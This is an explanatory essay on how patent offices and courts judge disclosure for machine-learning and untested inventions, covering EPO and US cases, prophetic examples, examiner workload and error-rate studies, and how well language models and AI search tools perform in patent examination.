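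Under the USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024), examiners are to keep using the Wands factors after *Amgen*, in every field of technology. One example is *In re Starrett*, which concerned a claim to a computer-readable medium for telepathic communication. The claim contained 47 "or" clauses and potentially covered more than 140 trillion versions (2^47). The examiner had to show only that the applicant had not described how the elements of the claim function, not that telepathy is impossible.

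### Photographs of a waste pit

An EPO Board of Appeal recently applied similar reasoning to machine learning. In *T 0048/24*, decided on 13 November 2025, it revoked Ebara Environmental Plant's patent on estimating the composition of waste from photographs. Operators of waste treatment plants already estimate composition by eye, and Ebara wanted software to do it so that the estimate could help control the crane or the incinerator.

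Claim 1 covered a device with three software units. The first generates training data associated with images of waste in a pit. The second trains a model on those data. The third feeds "data of" a new image into the model and obtains "a value representing composition of the waste".

Ebara's description contained no worked example. It did not pair any particular kind of image data with any particular output, gave no details of a model or how to train one, and reported no accuracy. It gave a formula, y = f(x, θ), where x is the input, y is the output and θ represents the internal parameters that training adjusts. This formula fits practically every machine learning method. The description then listed well-known and very different techniques. It stated that the model is constructed to give a correct output for a new input, but did not explain how.

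The claim was also very broad. "Data of" an image could mean the raw photograph, features extracted from it, or its average colour. The "value" could be the waste's density, its water content, the heat it gives off when burned, or an index of how flammable it is, which one drawing showed in steps of 1%. The board agreed with Ebara that an occasional wrong estimate would not matter, but an output had to contain some real information about the waste to "represent" its composition.

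To illustrate how much work this left to the reader, suppose there are 10 plausible kinds of input, 8 types of model and 5 outputs a plant might want. Trying every combination would take 10 × 8 × 5 = 400 training runs. If each run took a week, including preparing the data and checking the model, one engineer would need nearly eight years. Trying three settings for each model would bring the total to 1,200 runs. If Ebara had reported one combination that worked, with its accuracy, the engineer could have started there and varied one thing at a time.

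The board called the task a "comprehensive research programme" because the reader had no guidance on which combinations were promising and would have to try them all. It did not base this only on the breadth of the claim or the effort of any single run.

A team of AI agents with enough computing power might complete 400 training runs in a weekend, and *Wands* allows a large amount of routine work. The board did not have to decide whether such agents let applicants disclose less, because it judged Ebara's application by the general knowledge of its time. An applicant who argued that AI agents reduce how much must be disclosed would also risk an obviousness objection.

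Five weeks before the decision, Ebara filed the kind of example its patent lacked. It showed images of waste sorted into high, medium and low heat value, with statistics on the training data, details of the algorithm and an evaluation of its accuracy. The board accepted that this was one way of carrying out the invention successfully. But the details were not in the patent, and they were not common knowledge among engineers. Sorting waste into three groups also doesn't show how to estimate a flammability index accurate to 1%, or how to estimate something else.

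Ebara therefore lost its patent on an invention that worked in at least one form. It had offered eight fallback versions of the claim. The board considered seven of them, because Ebara had offered the other only in case the patent failed on novelty or inventive step. None of the seven was limited to the three-way sort, and one added only that the waste was "piled". Two years earlier, the EPO's opposition division had read the same description and rejected the challenge, which a competitor had brought.

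### No checklist for machine learning

The competitor had asked the board to apply criteria from two earlier decisions. One concerned a neural network that converts a blood pressure curve measured at the periphery of the body into the equivalent pressure in the aorta. According to the EPO's summary of the case, *T 161/18*, the application said that the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health, but it did not say which data were suitable or supply a suitable set. Hagel, a French patent practitioner, points out in *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data* that the board raised this objection itself. The examiners had refused the application only for lack of inventive step.

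The other decision, *T 1669/21* (2024), concerned the heat-resistant lining of vessels that hold molten metal. The patent owner claimed a way to calculate the lining's wear with a computer model, but named the model's inputs only as broad categories such as "material properties" and "metallurgical parameters". It argued that this did not matter, because machine learning automatically identifies the relevant inputs and gives the others little weight. It also argued that a steelworks could train the model on records it already keeps.

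The board pointed out that although a model can learn to ignore an irrelevant input, it cannot learn from an important one that nobody recorded. It also pointed out that a steelworks tries to keep its process as constant as possible, so its records contain little variation, and a model trained on them may pick up chance correlations. The board thought the owner had disclosed only the general idea of linking inputs to outputs through a "black box" and an assumption that success would follow by itself.

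| Decision | What the applicant described | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| T 161/18, blood pressure | A neural network, and advice to train it on varied patients | Suitable training data |
| T 1669/21, furnace lining | Broad categories of input, and wear as the output | A specific model, specific inputs, training data, any reproducible example |
| T 48/24, waste pit | The idea of estimating composition from images | Any specific combination of input, model and output, its accuracy, guidance on choosing one |

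The 2025 board refused to turn these gaps into a list of requirements. It saw no reason to treat machine learning differently from other inventions, and thought the necessary detail depends on the case. For example, if an applicant defines the inputs and outputs clearly, a skilled reader may be able to work out what model is needed. This is sensible, but it gives applicants little guidance. Reddie & Grose, a law firm, had already warned in *More guidance from EPO on sufficiency requirements for AI patent applications* (2024) that the furnace patent was an extreme case and did not show how much disclosure is enough. The firm still advised applicants to describe the architecture, the inputs and the training.

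All three decisions were based on what the applicants had written, not on any test by the office. Hagel notes that EPO examiners have generally paid little attention to sufficiency outside chemistry and pharmaceuticals, and that third parties are often the ones who raise it.

### Experiments that nobody ran

American applicants may even describe experiments that never took place. These descriptions are called prophetic examples, and Pioneer's untested guide RNAs are an instance. The USPTO's *Properly Presenting Prophetic and Working Examples in a Patent Application* (2021) explains that verb tense distinguishes them from working examples, which report experiments that were carried out. An applicant may predict a result in the present tense, as in "the compound is given to twenty mice and their tumours shrink", but commits fraud by knowingly using the past tense for an experiment that was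 never done.

The office recommends labelling prophetic examples but does not require it. Examiners normally accept reported results, real or predicted, unless they have a reasonable basis to question them. If the wording leaves it unclear whether an experiment happened, an examiner can reject the claim. The applicant can then supply real results or explain why the prediction is likely to be right.

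In *Prophetic Patents* (2019), Janet Freilich, a law professor at Fordham University, measured how common the practice is. She collected 2,214,558 American patents and applications in chemistry and biology, published between 1976 and 2017, and sorted their 12,300,156 examples by tense. At least 17% of the examples, or about two million, were prophetic, although some appear twice because an application later became a patent. Of the patents that had any examples, at least 24% included a prophetic one. Her method would miss made-up experiments dishonestly written in the past tense, because it would count them as real.

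One of her examples is a patent on a plant extract. It describes a 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer whose tumour is smaller after three years on the extract. There was no such patient, and real experiments had found the compound extremely toxic.

Freilich found that 99% of the scientific articles that cited prophetic examples did so as if the experiments had been done. Patent lawyers know that the present tense marks an experiment as hypothetical, but a biologist looking for a dose has no reason to know this.

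Freilich and Lisa Ouellette acknowledge in *Science Fiction* (2019) that patents on untested inventions may bring ideas into the open sooner and may help small firms raise money by settling their rights early. They also give the counterargument that early patents may discourage the work of developing an idea. Freilich's data offer little support for the benefits. Small companies use prophetic examples less than large ones do, and patents with more of these examples tend to be narrower and less valuable. Owners also frequently abandon such patents. These are correlations, though, and applicants may spend less on testing inventions they consider less promising.

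She would keep the predictions but treat them as hypotheses. Applicants would label them, give a reason for expecting each result, and have a grace period after filing to replace them with data. The law would stop presuming that the examples work as written. Her proposal suits AI output rather well, because the reason for expecting a result could be the name of the model and how often its earlier predictions of the same kind were right.

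European law also allows hypothetical examples. The French watchdog Inf'OGM describes an opposition in which the EPO accepted that one such example, a protocol for producing an antibody, could in theory be enough. The patent owner could not show that it was enough in that case, and the EPO revoked the patent.

### The patent on Hwang's stem cells

The rules on tense depend on the applicant being honest. In May 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk and his team reported in *Science* that they had cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. Within months it emerged that they had faked the data, and the journal retracted the paper. On 11 February 2014 the US office granted Hwang a patent on the discredited technique, as Freilich recounts. The stem cell scientist Jeanne Loring said her first reaction was that you can't patent something that doesn't exist.

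The patent office told the *New York Times* that the system operates on an honour code and that examiners cannot independently verify what applicants claim. This describes the procedure accurately but is less satisfying as an excuse. Examiners could have learned without a laboratory that Hwang's results were in doubt, because the retraction had been news around the world, and the office's own rule allows them to question results when they have a reasonable basis.

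By the time the patent was granted, another scientist, Shoukhrat Mitalipov, appeared to have achieved what Hwang had only claimed. This helps explain how Hwang's application could look acceptable on paper, since it described something that turned out to be possible, in language other biologists could follow. It does not vindicate the patent, because one team's success with its own methods is weak evidence that another team's instructions worked years earlier.

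### When the office wants to see it work

Examiners ask for proof when an invention seems to contradict established science. American law lets the patent office require a model, or a specimen of a substance for inspection or experiment. The examiners' manual singles out perpetual motion as the case where they will want a working model.

The best-known test of this kind involved Joseph Newman, a Mississippi inventor who said his machine put out more energy than it took in. The patent office refused him a patent, and he sued. The court appointed a special master, a former head of the patent office, who found overwhelming paper evidence that the machine worked. The judge was not satisfied and ordered Newman to hand the machine over to the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory.

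The Bureau's engineers measured the input and output power and reported in 1986 that the input exceeded the output under every condition they tried. Newman objected to the test setup, but the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Newman v. Quigg* in 1989. The measurements showed that an experienced patent official had reached the wrong conclusion from the documents and testimony.

The office could not do this for every application, and Newman's case took years. An examiner asks for proof because a claim is implausible, not because it is important or because a mistake would have serious consequences. So a machine that would break the law of conservation of energy gets tested, while a molecule that resembles a hundred known drugs does not. Generative models learn from what chemists have already published, so their suggestions tend to look plausible whether or not they work, and examiners will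 seldom ask for proof.

### Handing over the thing itself

Some inventions cannot be reproduced from written instructions alone. A microbiologist who finds a useful bacterium in one handful of soil cannot tell readers how to find it again. Patent law therefore lets the applicant deposit a sample in a public collection, which, once the patent issues, sends samples to anyone who asks. The Federal Circuit explains in *Wands* that a deposit is needed when readers cannot get the living material elsewhere or produce it without undue experimentation.

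Wands and his co-inventors had deposited one of their cell lines with the American Type Culture Collection. The deposit let anyone run the hepatitis test with that line's antibody, but the inventors accepted that it did not enable their broader claims to a whole group of antibodies. They won because their written instructions were good enough to produce other antibodies in the group.

A trained neural network, like a cell line, is hard to reproduce from a written description. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody could usefully print in a patent, and someone who repeats the training with different data may get a different result. The World Intellectual Property Organization asked in a 2020 issues paper whether a deposit system for algorithms, like the one for microorganisms, would be useful. Models would be easier to store than cells, which have to be kept frozen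 and can die, because a copy of a model is exact and costs almost nothing to keep.

Training data could also be deposited. In a 2018 statement that Hagel quotes, the five largest patent offices agreed that an applicant can meet the disclosure requirement by explaining how the model was trained and providing the data. They offered this as an example, not a rule. Hagel thinks that giving the public access to the data is generally impractical and that applicants would not want it because of confidentiality. Medical records like those in the blood pressure case would also raise privacy problems.

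He suggests following the precedent of software. Applicants sometimes filed their source code until it became accepted that a description was enough if a programmer could write the code from it. Similarly, an applicant could explain how to choose and process suitable data without handing any over. Such an explanation would probably have saved the blood pressure application, which specified little more than that the patients should vary.

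Depositing a model would have helped Ebara less. Anyone could have run its three-way classifier and checked the accuracy on new photographs, which is more than most patents allow. But people could not have learned from one classifier how to build all the others that the claim covered, and Wands's single cell line had the same limitation. A deposit also does not prove that an invention works. A culture collection only checks that the cells are alive, so someone else has to test whether they do what the applicant promised. A deposited model would need the same kind of testing.

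### A molecule that exists only on a screen

Suppose the chemist files a patent application on molecule A before anyone has made it. Her evidence is a computed score indicating that A should fit into the disease-related protein and block it. The score supports some statements about A much better than others.

| Statement | What the computed score adds |
|---|---|
| A chemist can make A | Nothing, unless the software also planned a synthesis |
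| A binds to the protein | Some support, depending on how often such predictions have been right |
| A blocks the protein in living cells | Less, since A may not get into the cell |
| A treats the disease | Very little, since blocking the protein may not help patients |

The second row is the one people can quantify. If chemists have made 50 of the model's earlier suggestions for similar proteins and 10 worked, A has roughly a one in five chance of working, before anyone considers its particular features. The same score from a model without such a record is much weaker evidence that A will work. A confident output can't replace a track record, since chemists have already disputed some materials that AI systems predicted.

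American law does not require her to have made A. The USPTO generally does not require efficacy data, and applicants do not have to guarantee that a prophetic example works. If A is an ordinary molecule and she describes a believable route for making it, the USPTO may well allow a claim to the compound. South Korea's patent office would refuse the claim as untested.

A claim to treating a disease is risky without test results. In *In re '318 Patent Infringement Litigation* (2009), the Federal Circuit considered a patent on using galantamine, a known compound, to treat Alzheimer's disease. The applicant had explained why it might work but had no test results, and the court held that this was only a hypothesis and a proposal for testing it. The patent was invalid because the animal tests had finished too late to count, even though galantamine did work and doctors were prescribing it for Alzheimer's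 by the time of the decision.

A computed score is hard to place on either side of this line, because it is more specific than a general theory about a disease but less specific than an experiment in a dish. A court would probably want expert evidence on whether chemists trusted that kind of prediction on the filing date, and the answer could differ between two models released a year apart.

### Evidence that arrives after filing

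If she makes A one year after filing and it works, she can use the result for some purposes in Europe. The rule starts from an earlier decision, G 1/03. According to the EPO's summary, failure to achieve an effect is a problem of sufficiency if the claim states the effect, and of inventive step if the effect appears only in the description, as the reason the invention is worth having.

The EPO's highest tribunal, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, held in G 2/21 (2023), a case about a mixture of insecticides, that the office may not disregard evidence of an effect solely because it dates from after the filing. An applicant may rely on the effect for inventive step if a skilled reader of the original application would have understood it to be part of the technical teaching and embodied in the same invention. The Enlarged Board was stricter about claims to a medical use, where the application must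 make the treatment credible when filed and later experiments cannot make up for a failure to do so.

The wording of the claim therefore matters a great deal for the chemist. Suppose her application says that A blocks the protein, and she claims only the compound. Later laboratory results that confirm this effect can help show an inventive step, because the application already stated it. If the results instead show that A kills a fungus, which the application never mentioned, they are unlikely to help. If she claims A for use in treating the disease, the computed score must make that treatment credible, either alone or together with what researchers already knew about the protein.

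The American and European cases are fairly consistent that later evidence can confirm what an applicant taught but cannot supply instructions the application lacked. Wands reported an eleventh fusion, done after filing, and the court gave it some weight because it showed that his instructions worked when he repeated them. Ebara's late example showed that a system of the kind it had in mind could work, but the instructions for building it were new.

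This gives the chemist a reason to make and test molecule A before she files, but also a reason not to wait. Other chemists may be using the same model, and a rival who files on A first can get the patent with only a score and a plausible recipe.

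## How often examiners err, and whether AI tools help them

The chemist's application will go to a single examiner, who has a fixed number of hours to review it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the average at about 20 hours per application. According to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025), the search for prior art can take about half of that. In the remaining time, the examiner has to read the application, write the office actions and answer the applicant's arguments.

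The hours allowed for examining an application depend on the technology and the examiner's seniority. An examiner who gets 16.6 hours for an application on a fishing lure gets 27.7 for one on satellite communication. A junior examiner gets 30.2 hours for the fishing lure application, more than double what the most senior examiner gets.

The office measures examiners' output in "counts". The first office action earns 1.25 counts and later steps earn up to 0.5 each, so examiners have little time for the later rounds. One examiner told GAO that the office allows four hours for a final rejection, even when the applicant has rewritten every claim. Examiners can earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality.

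GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners. In most of the groups, examiners said they often do not complete a thorough search. One examiner called asking for extra time "a cardinal sin". But most people would like more time for their work, so these complaints don't show that the shortage of time changes any decisions.

### Promotions that cut the hours

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed the same examiners through their careers, so that other differences between rushed and unhurried examiners would not be mistaken for effects of time pressure. Each promotion on the federal pay scale cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10 to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the fields given the most time, an examiner had 45.1 hours per application at the junior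 grade GS-7 and 23.4 at the senior grade GS-14. For compound tools, the hours fell from 19.7 to 10.2.

The two law professors matched more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012 to staff records for about 9,000 examiners. Grant rates rose with every promotion. By GS-14, an examiner's rate was 18.6 percentage points higher than at GS-7. After they controlled for years of experience, the rise was 10.3 points. The office as a whole granted 68% of these applications.

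Experience doesn't explain the pattern well. Examiners who stayed at one grade for long enough tended to grant less, then granted more again after their next promotion. Lighter supervision is a stronger alternative explanation, because GS-14 examiners can sign off their own decisions, but grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no such authority. Obviousness rejections declined the most, as one would expect if examiners were short of time, since these rejections take the longest to prepare and require the examiner to piece several documents together.

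An examiner who is short of time could wrongly grant a claim or wrongly refuse one. American law makes wrongful grants more likely, because an examiner who can't state a good reason to refuse a claim must allow it.

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the extra patents were weaker by studying about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the offices spend more on each application. Patents from GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than patents from GS-7 examiners. The extra patents were therefore probably weaker than average, though not necessarily invalid.

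They estimated that if every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7 examiner, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. This is an extrapolation, since a veteran might not use 45 hours the way a newcomer does. The data are also old. The office added two hours per application in 2010 and about 9% more time in 2019. It told GAO that noncompliant office actions in its quality data fell by 27% between fiscal years 2020 and 2023, but it never rigorously tested whether the extra time caused the drop.

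### The luck of the draw

Applicants can't choose their examiner, and which one they get matters. *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) followed nearly 10,000 applications from January 2001. Examiners with at least eight years at the patent office granted patents 11 percentage points more often than those in their first two years. The patents they granted listed nearly two fewer earlier patents found by the examiner, and were 13 percentage points more likely to have been granted without any rejection.

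Lemley and Sampat checked the files to see whether veterans had received better applications and found no sign that theirs were systematically different. They also interviewed about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors, who said that supervisors mostly assigned applications within a subclass by the last digit of the serial number.

Of the inventions, 2,761 also had a European application for comparison. Veterans and newcomers were about equally likely to grant a US patent if the EPO had granted one, but veterans were more likely to grant one if the EPO had rejected the application. Lemley and Sampat were reluctant to treat the EPO's decisions as correct, and without a correct answer nobody can say whether the veterans were too lenient or the newcomers too strict.

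Frakes and Wasserman later used pay-grade data that this study lacked. They concluded that much of the gap came from senior examiners having less time for each application and from differences between generations of recruits. Experience alone first raised an examiner's grant rate and then lowered it.

Seniority explains only part of the variation. Lemley and Sampat quote earlier researchers who concluded that "there may be as many patent offices as there are patent examiners." In Lemley and Sampat's own data, the field of technology explained about 18% of the variation in how many earlier patents examiners cited. The field and the examiner's identity together explained 53%.

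### One invention at five offices

When two patent offices disagree about an invention, one may have made a mistake, or they may have different standards. de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Low-quality patents in the eye of the beholder*, tried to separate these explanations. They studied 408,133 inventions from 2000 to 2006 that at least two of the world's five largest patent offices had examined. The offices disagreed on 31% of them.

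Their statistical model gives each invention a merit, c, which is the same everywhere, and each office a standard, s. Each decision also has a random error, e, for things such as the examiner's mood. Leaving out some adjustments, such as one for local applicants, an office grants a patent if

c − s − e > 0.

A grant counts as a mistake if the invention's merit was below the office's own standard and the office granted the patent only because of the error. On the model's scale, that standard is 0 in China, about 0.9 in the United States and about 2.4 in Japan. Granting a patent for an invention with a merit of 1.5 would therefore be a mistake in Japan but not in the United States.

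| Office | Its grants that another office refused | Because its standard is lower | Because it made a mistake | Because another office made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.2% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Europe | 21.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| South Korea | 25.7% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| Japan | 13.9% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| China | 26.9% | 16.8% | 0.2% | 9.9% |

The American figure of 1.2% measures how consistently the office applies its own standard, not how high that standard is. An office that granted every application would make no mistaken grants by this definition, and China, which granted 96% of the applications in the sample, comes close. Japan has the most mistaken grants largely because its standard is the highest. By the same measure, the American office wrongly refused more than four times as many applications as it wrongly granted.

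This also helps reconcile the 1.2% with the tens of thousands of extra patents that Frakes and Wasserman attribute to examiners' lack of time. If a lack of time makes a whole office more lenient, most of that leniency appears in the model as a low standard.

The method also cannot detect a mistake unless the offices disagree. If every office misses the same doctoral thesis, the patents count as correct everywhere.

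### How the office marks its own work

USPTO reviewers check about 12,000 randomly chosen office actions a year, or 1% of the total. In fiscal year 2023, between 92% and 98% of the actions complied with each of four legal requirements: eligible subject matter, novelty, non-obviousness and clear disclosure. Only 84% complied with all four, because different actions can fail different requirements. If 4% of actions failed each requirement and none failed more than one, 16% would fail at least one.

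The sample behind that 16% includes rejections as well as grants, and either can be faulty, so the figure isn't the share of bad patents. Reviewers can also miss errors. GAO found that managers reopened and changed 41 reviews between fiscal year 2021 and May 2024, 39 of them from noncompliant to compliant. Managers rarely looked for errors the reviewers had missed, and the office has a policy against raising new problems at that stage.

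Supervisors' reviews of individual examiners are even weaker. A supervisor should check at least eight of an examiner's actions a year, but the office divides the errors by all the actions the examiner completed, not by the number checked. An examiner who completes 140 actions and has a clear error in all eight reviewed gets an error rate of 8/140, or 5.7%, which is within the 6.49% limit for a passing grade. About 84% of examiners received one of the two highest ratings for quality in fiscal year 2023. The Commerce Department's inspector general (2025) audited the office's quality reviews of continuing applications and concluded that the review program needed strengthening.

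### Why court results are a poor guide

Critics of the office often cite a much higher error rate. According to one study that GAO cites, about 40% of the patents challenged in federal court turn out to be invalid. At the office's appeal board, challengers fully or partly defeated about a third of the patents in trials that ended in fiscal year 2023.

Suppose an office has issued 1,000 patents, ten of them reach a final judgment, and the court strikes down four. The invalidity rate in court is 40%, but the share of all 1,000 patents that are bad could be anywhere from 0.4%, if the other 990 are all sound, to 99.4%, if they are all bad. Patents that reach a final judgment aren't typical, so the court's decisions alone can't narrow that range.

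Companies fight over patents that are worth money, and they tend to settle when both sides can predict the winner. Patents that reach judgment are therefore unusually valuable and doubtful. Fewer than 1% of US patents are challenged at the appeal board, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.1% go to trial.

Challengers can also spend far more on a search than an examiner can. The office studied the patents that its appeal board had overturned and found that the examiner had usually never seen the decisive prior art. This is a fair criticism of the search, but it doesn't show that the examiner misjudged the documents she had.

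Some researchers have tried to correct for this selection. One of them, Miller, estimated in 2013 that 28% of all US patents were invalid. De Rassenfosse and colleagues object that he corrected for which disputes reach a hearing but not for which patents are disputed. Nobody has a trustworthy figure for all patents. Getting one would require taking a random sample of granted patents and searching for prior art against each as hard as a litigant would.

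### The case for not looking harder

Mark Lemley argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) that even if the office grants many bad patents, it may not be worth trying much harder to stop them. He estimated that at most about 2% of patents ever lead to a lawsuit, and that few of the others earn royalties. Examining every application thoroughly would therefore spend most of the effort on patents that don't matter, whereas courts examine only those that somebody cares about.

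The office received about 527,000 new applications in 2024. Spending another 20 hours on each would take 10.5 million hours, almost all of it on patents that nobody would ever challenge. If an examiner spends 1,500 hours a year on examination, the office would need about 7,000 examiners on top of the 8,944 it had.

Lemley had little data in 2001 and had to assume how much extra time would help. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), Frakes and Wasserman replaced his assumptions with estimates from their own research and reached the opposite conclusion, that the savings on lawsuits and drawn-out applications would more than pay for the additional hours.

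Another objection is that a bad patent can do harm without reaching court. A small company that receives a threatening letter may pay for a licence, or drop the product, because a lawsuit would cost more. No court record would show this. If the company does fight, the judge starts by presuming that the patent is valid, even though Lemley argues that examiners are right not to look very hard.

Lemley's argument is stronger for the many patents that their owners forget about. But an examiner can't easily tell on the filing date whether an application will lead to one of them.

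The office takes a position close to Lemley's. Its officials told GAO that additional time brings diminishing returns and that applicants are satisfied with the current quality. But applicants want patents, and a bad patent usually harms someone else. Frakes and Wasserman have since proposed three reforms (The Hamilton Project, 2023). The office would give examiners more time, particularly at the higher grades, and would limit repeat applications. It would also raise examination fees and abolish the fee it collects when a patent issues, since that fee gives it a financial reason to grant patents.

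### If more of the applications are bad

The quality of granted patents depends on the applications as well as on the examiners. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications, and 300 of them don't deserve a patent. If examiners refuse 80% of those 300 and wrongly refuse 10% of the other 700, they grant 60 bad patents and 630 good ones, so about 9% of the grants are bad.

Now suppose that 600 of the 1,000 are bad, perhaps because applications have become easier to draft. The table shows what happens if examiners are as good as before, and if they catch only 60% of the bad applications because the new ones are more polished or examiners have less time for each.

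| | 300 bad, 80% caught | 600 bad, 80% caught | 600 bad, 60% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad patents granted | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| Good patents granted | 630 | 360 | 360 |
| Bad share of all grants | 9% | 25% | 40% |
| Wrong decisions, grants and refusals together | 13% | 16% | 28% |

In general, if b is the share of applications that are bad, d the share of bad ones that examiners catch, and f the share of good ones that they wrongly refuse, the bad share of grants is

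b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

Examiners are equally skilled in the first two columns, and their overall error rate rises only from 13% to 16%, but the share of granted patents that are bad nearly triples. An office that tracked only its error rate could easily miss this. To bring the share back to 9% with 600 bad applications, examiners would have to catch about 94% of them.

### Filings, backlog and AI drafting

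The number of new applications has grown moderately, from the roughly 450,000 a year that Lemley and Sampat reported to about 527,000 in fiscal year 2024. Much of that increase came before people could use chatbots to draft patents.

The backlog is a more pressing problem. It reached 838,000 applications in January 2025, according to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026). At 20 hours per application, each examiner the office had in 2024 would need nearly 1,900 hours, or about a working year, to clear it if no new applications came in. In May 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025) still put the backlog above 830,000.

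The office set a goal in September 2025 for reducing the backlog, and by April 2026 it had announced that it had "turned the corner". In November 2026 GAO warned that the effort put examiner retention and the quality of examiners' work at risk. Brachmann (2026), in *GAO Report*, calls the goals unsustainable if staff strain and departures continue. Frakes and Wasserman's results suggest that examiners will grant more weak patents if they speed up to clear the backlog.

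It isn't clear whether AI drafting has added to the volume of applications. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted applications to human-drafted ones in blind tests, as Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports. This is evidence that the drafts read well, but it doesn't show that companies file more of them. Filing totals don't show this either, because they don't separate AI-drafted applications from the rest.

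Better drafting could help examiners, because a clear application is quicker to read and compare with the prior art. But it could also make bad applications harder to spot. Clumsy writing is sometimes a sign that the applicant doesn't understand the invention, and a model can fix the writing in a bad application as easily as in a good one.

### Search tools and evasive wording

Examiners have had search software for years, but some applicants write in ways that defeat it. An applicant can call a plant pot a "root-zone containment vessel" to make earlier pots harder to find. *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities* (2020), by Prithwiraj Choudhury, Evan Starr and Rajshree Agarwal, reports an experiment on this problem in which graduate students acted as examiners. Some used a machine-learning search tool and others used traditional keyword searches, and some received advice from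 an expert in the field.

The tool tended to return documents worded like the claim. Finding the most relevant prior art took knowledge of the field, which let people search for terms the applicant had left out. The students were not trained examiners, and the tool was much more primitive than a current language model, which would easily identify the vessel as a plant pot. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, though applicants still have the same reason to write evasively.

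The USPTO has since built AI into its own search system. One feature finds patents similar to the application, and another finds documents similar to one the examiner has selected. Examiners had run more than 1.3 million queries with these features by September 2023. GAO points out that the office counted the queries but never assessed whether they led examiners to better prior art. In the office's surveys from that period, examiners said the AI tools prolonged their work and were not yet useful.

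The office could test an AI search tool the way it has already tested the lists of prior art that applicants supply. In 2024 a group of its examiners decided whether each invention was patentable before reading the applicant's list. About 93% did not change their first office action after reading it, according to preliminary results reported by GAO. To test an AI tool, examiners would finish their own search before seeing what the tool found. A changed decision would show that the tool had made a difference, and a second examiner could judge whether the change was right.

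### Language models as judges of novelty

After finding a relevant document, an examiner must decide whether it contains every element of the claim. *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (Ikoma and Mitamura, 2025) tested language models on this decision, using 3,975 US computing applications from 2014 and 2015 that examiners had initially rejected for lack of novelty. The Japan Patent Office sponsored the project.

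Each application supplied one of two kinds of test item. A "non-novel" item paired the original claim with the passages that the examiner had cited against it. A "novel" item paired cited passages with the applicant's amended claim, which the office had allowed. The model had to classify each item as novel or non-novel. It was given the relevant passages, so it didn't have to search for them. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

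The models were Longformer, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o. The largest version of Llama 3 did best, scoring 62% when the prompt included two worked examples and asked for an explanation before the answer. GPT-4o's best score was 58%. One of the researchers tried 20 items and got 12 right.

The models did better when they were given only the claim, without any prior art, with GPT-4o reaching 73%. Nobody can judge novelty from a claim alone, so the model must have used other clues. Length is an obvious candidate, because applicants usually add words when they amend a claim to get it allowed. Ikoma and Mitamura balanced the lengths in their training data but not in the main test set. A high score on such a test might therefore mean that a model has learned what an allowed claim looks like.

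The best model was also heavily biased towards answering "novel". It correctly classified 92% of the novel claims but only 33% of the non-novel ones, and an examiner with the same error rates would grant far too many patents. It often missed what a passage implied without stating, or failed to identify a specific device in the old document as an example of the general term in the claim.

When the model did call a claim non-novel, it was right 81% of the time, but half of the test items were non-novel. In the invented office, only 60 of the 690 grants are bad. If the model performed equally well there as a second check on patents that examiners are about to grant, it would flag 20 of the bad patents and 50 of the good ones, so only 28% of its warnings would be right. An examiner would have to reopen 70 files to stop 20 bad patents, which might still be worthwhile. The result would be worse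 if the model and the examiners tend to miss the same things.

PANORAMA, a later benchmark that Hyunseung Lim and colleagues published in 2025, uses 8,143 US examination records and divides the examiner's work into steps. The models tested were fairly good at picking out relevant prior art and finding the right paragraphs in it, but they struggled to decide whether a claim was new and non-obvious.

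Neither result is a good guide to current models, which would probably do much better. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024 and the models in PANORAMA from 2025 or earlier, so all of them are several generations behind those available in late 2026. Repeating the tests on newer models would require recent applications, because the models may have learned the office's decisions on the old ones from their training data.

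### A pilot with 76 applications

The USPTO launched an AI search pilot in October 2025 that gives applicants a list of up to ten documents, ranked by relevance, and a search string to run in the office's database (Borella, 2026). Applicants don't have to respond, but if the list includes a damaging document, they can act before examination begins.

If this works, the examiner gets a better application and wastes less time on claims that would fail. The applicant might also learn which words to avoid. But an invention may still not be new after its claim is amended to get around ten documents, so the examiner still has to search for others.

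The office planned to accept at least 3,200 applications, with at least 400 from each of its main technology groups. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026) reports that it had received 169 petitions and granted 76 by mid-April 2026. The office waived the fee and extended the pilot to 1 June to learn more about whether the program was effective.

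Seventy-six applications are about 2% of the target and fewer than ten per technology group. Even results from the full 3,200 would have been hard to interpret, because applicants volunteered, and those who want to know about prior art early may write better applications anyway. If the office had chosen at random which volunteers received the search results, it could have compared the two groups' claims and the prior art that examiners later found. GAO had already criticised the office's earlier pilots on similar grounds, noting that seven of the 14 it examined had no criteria for deciding whether to expand them.

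Meanwhile, the office has moved ahead with other tools. By September 2026, it had more than 20 AI capabilities and was considering more for drafting and searching (Will, 2026, *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says*). The next month, Acting Commissioner for Patents Barry Schindler said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*).

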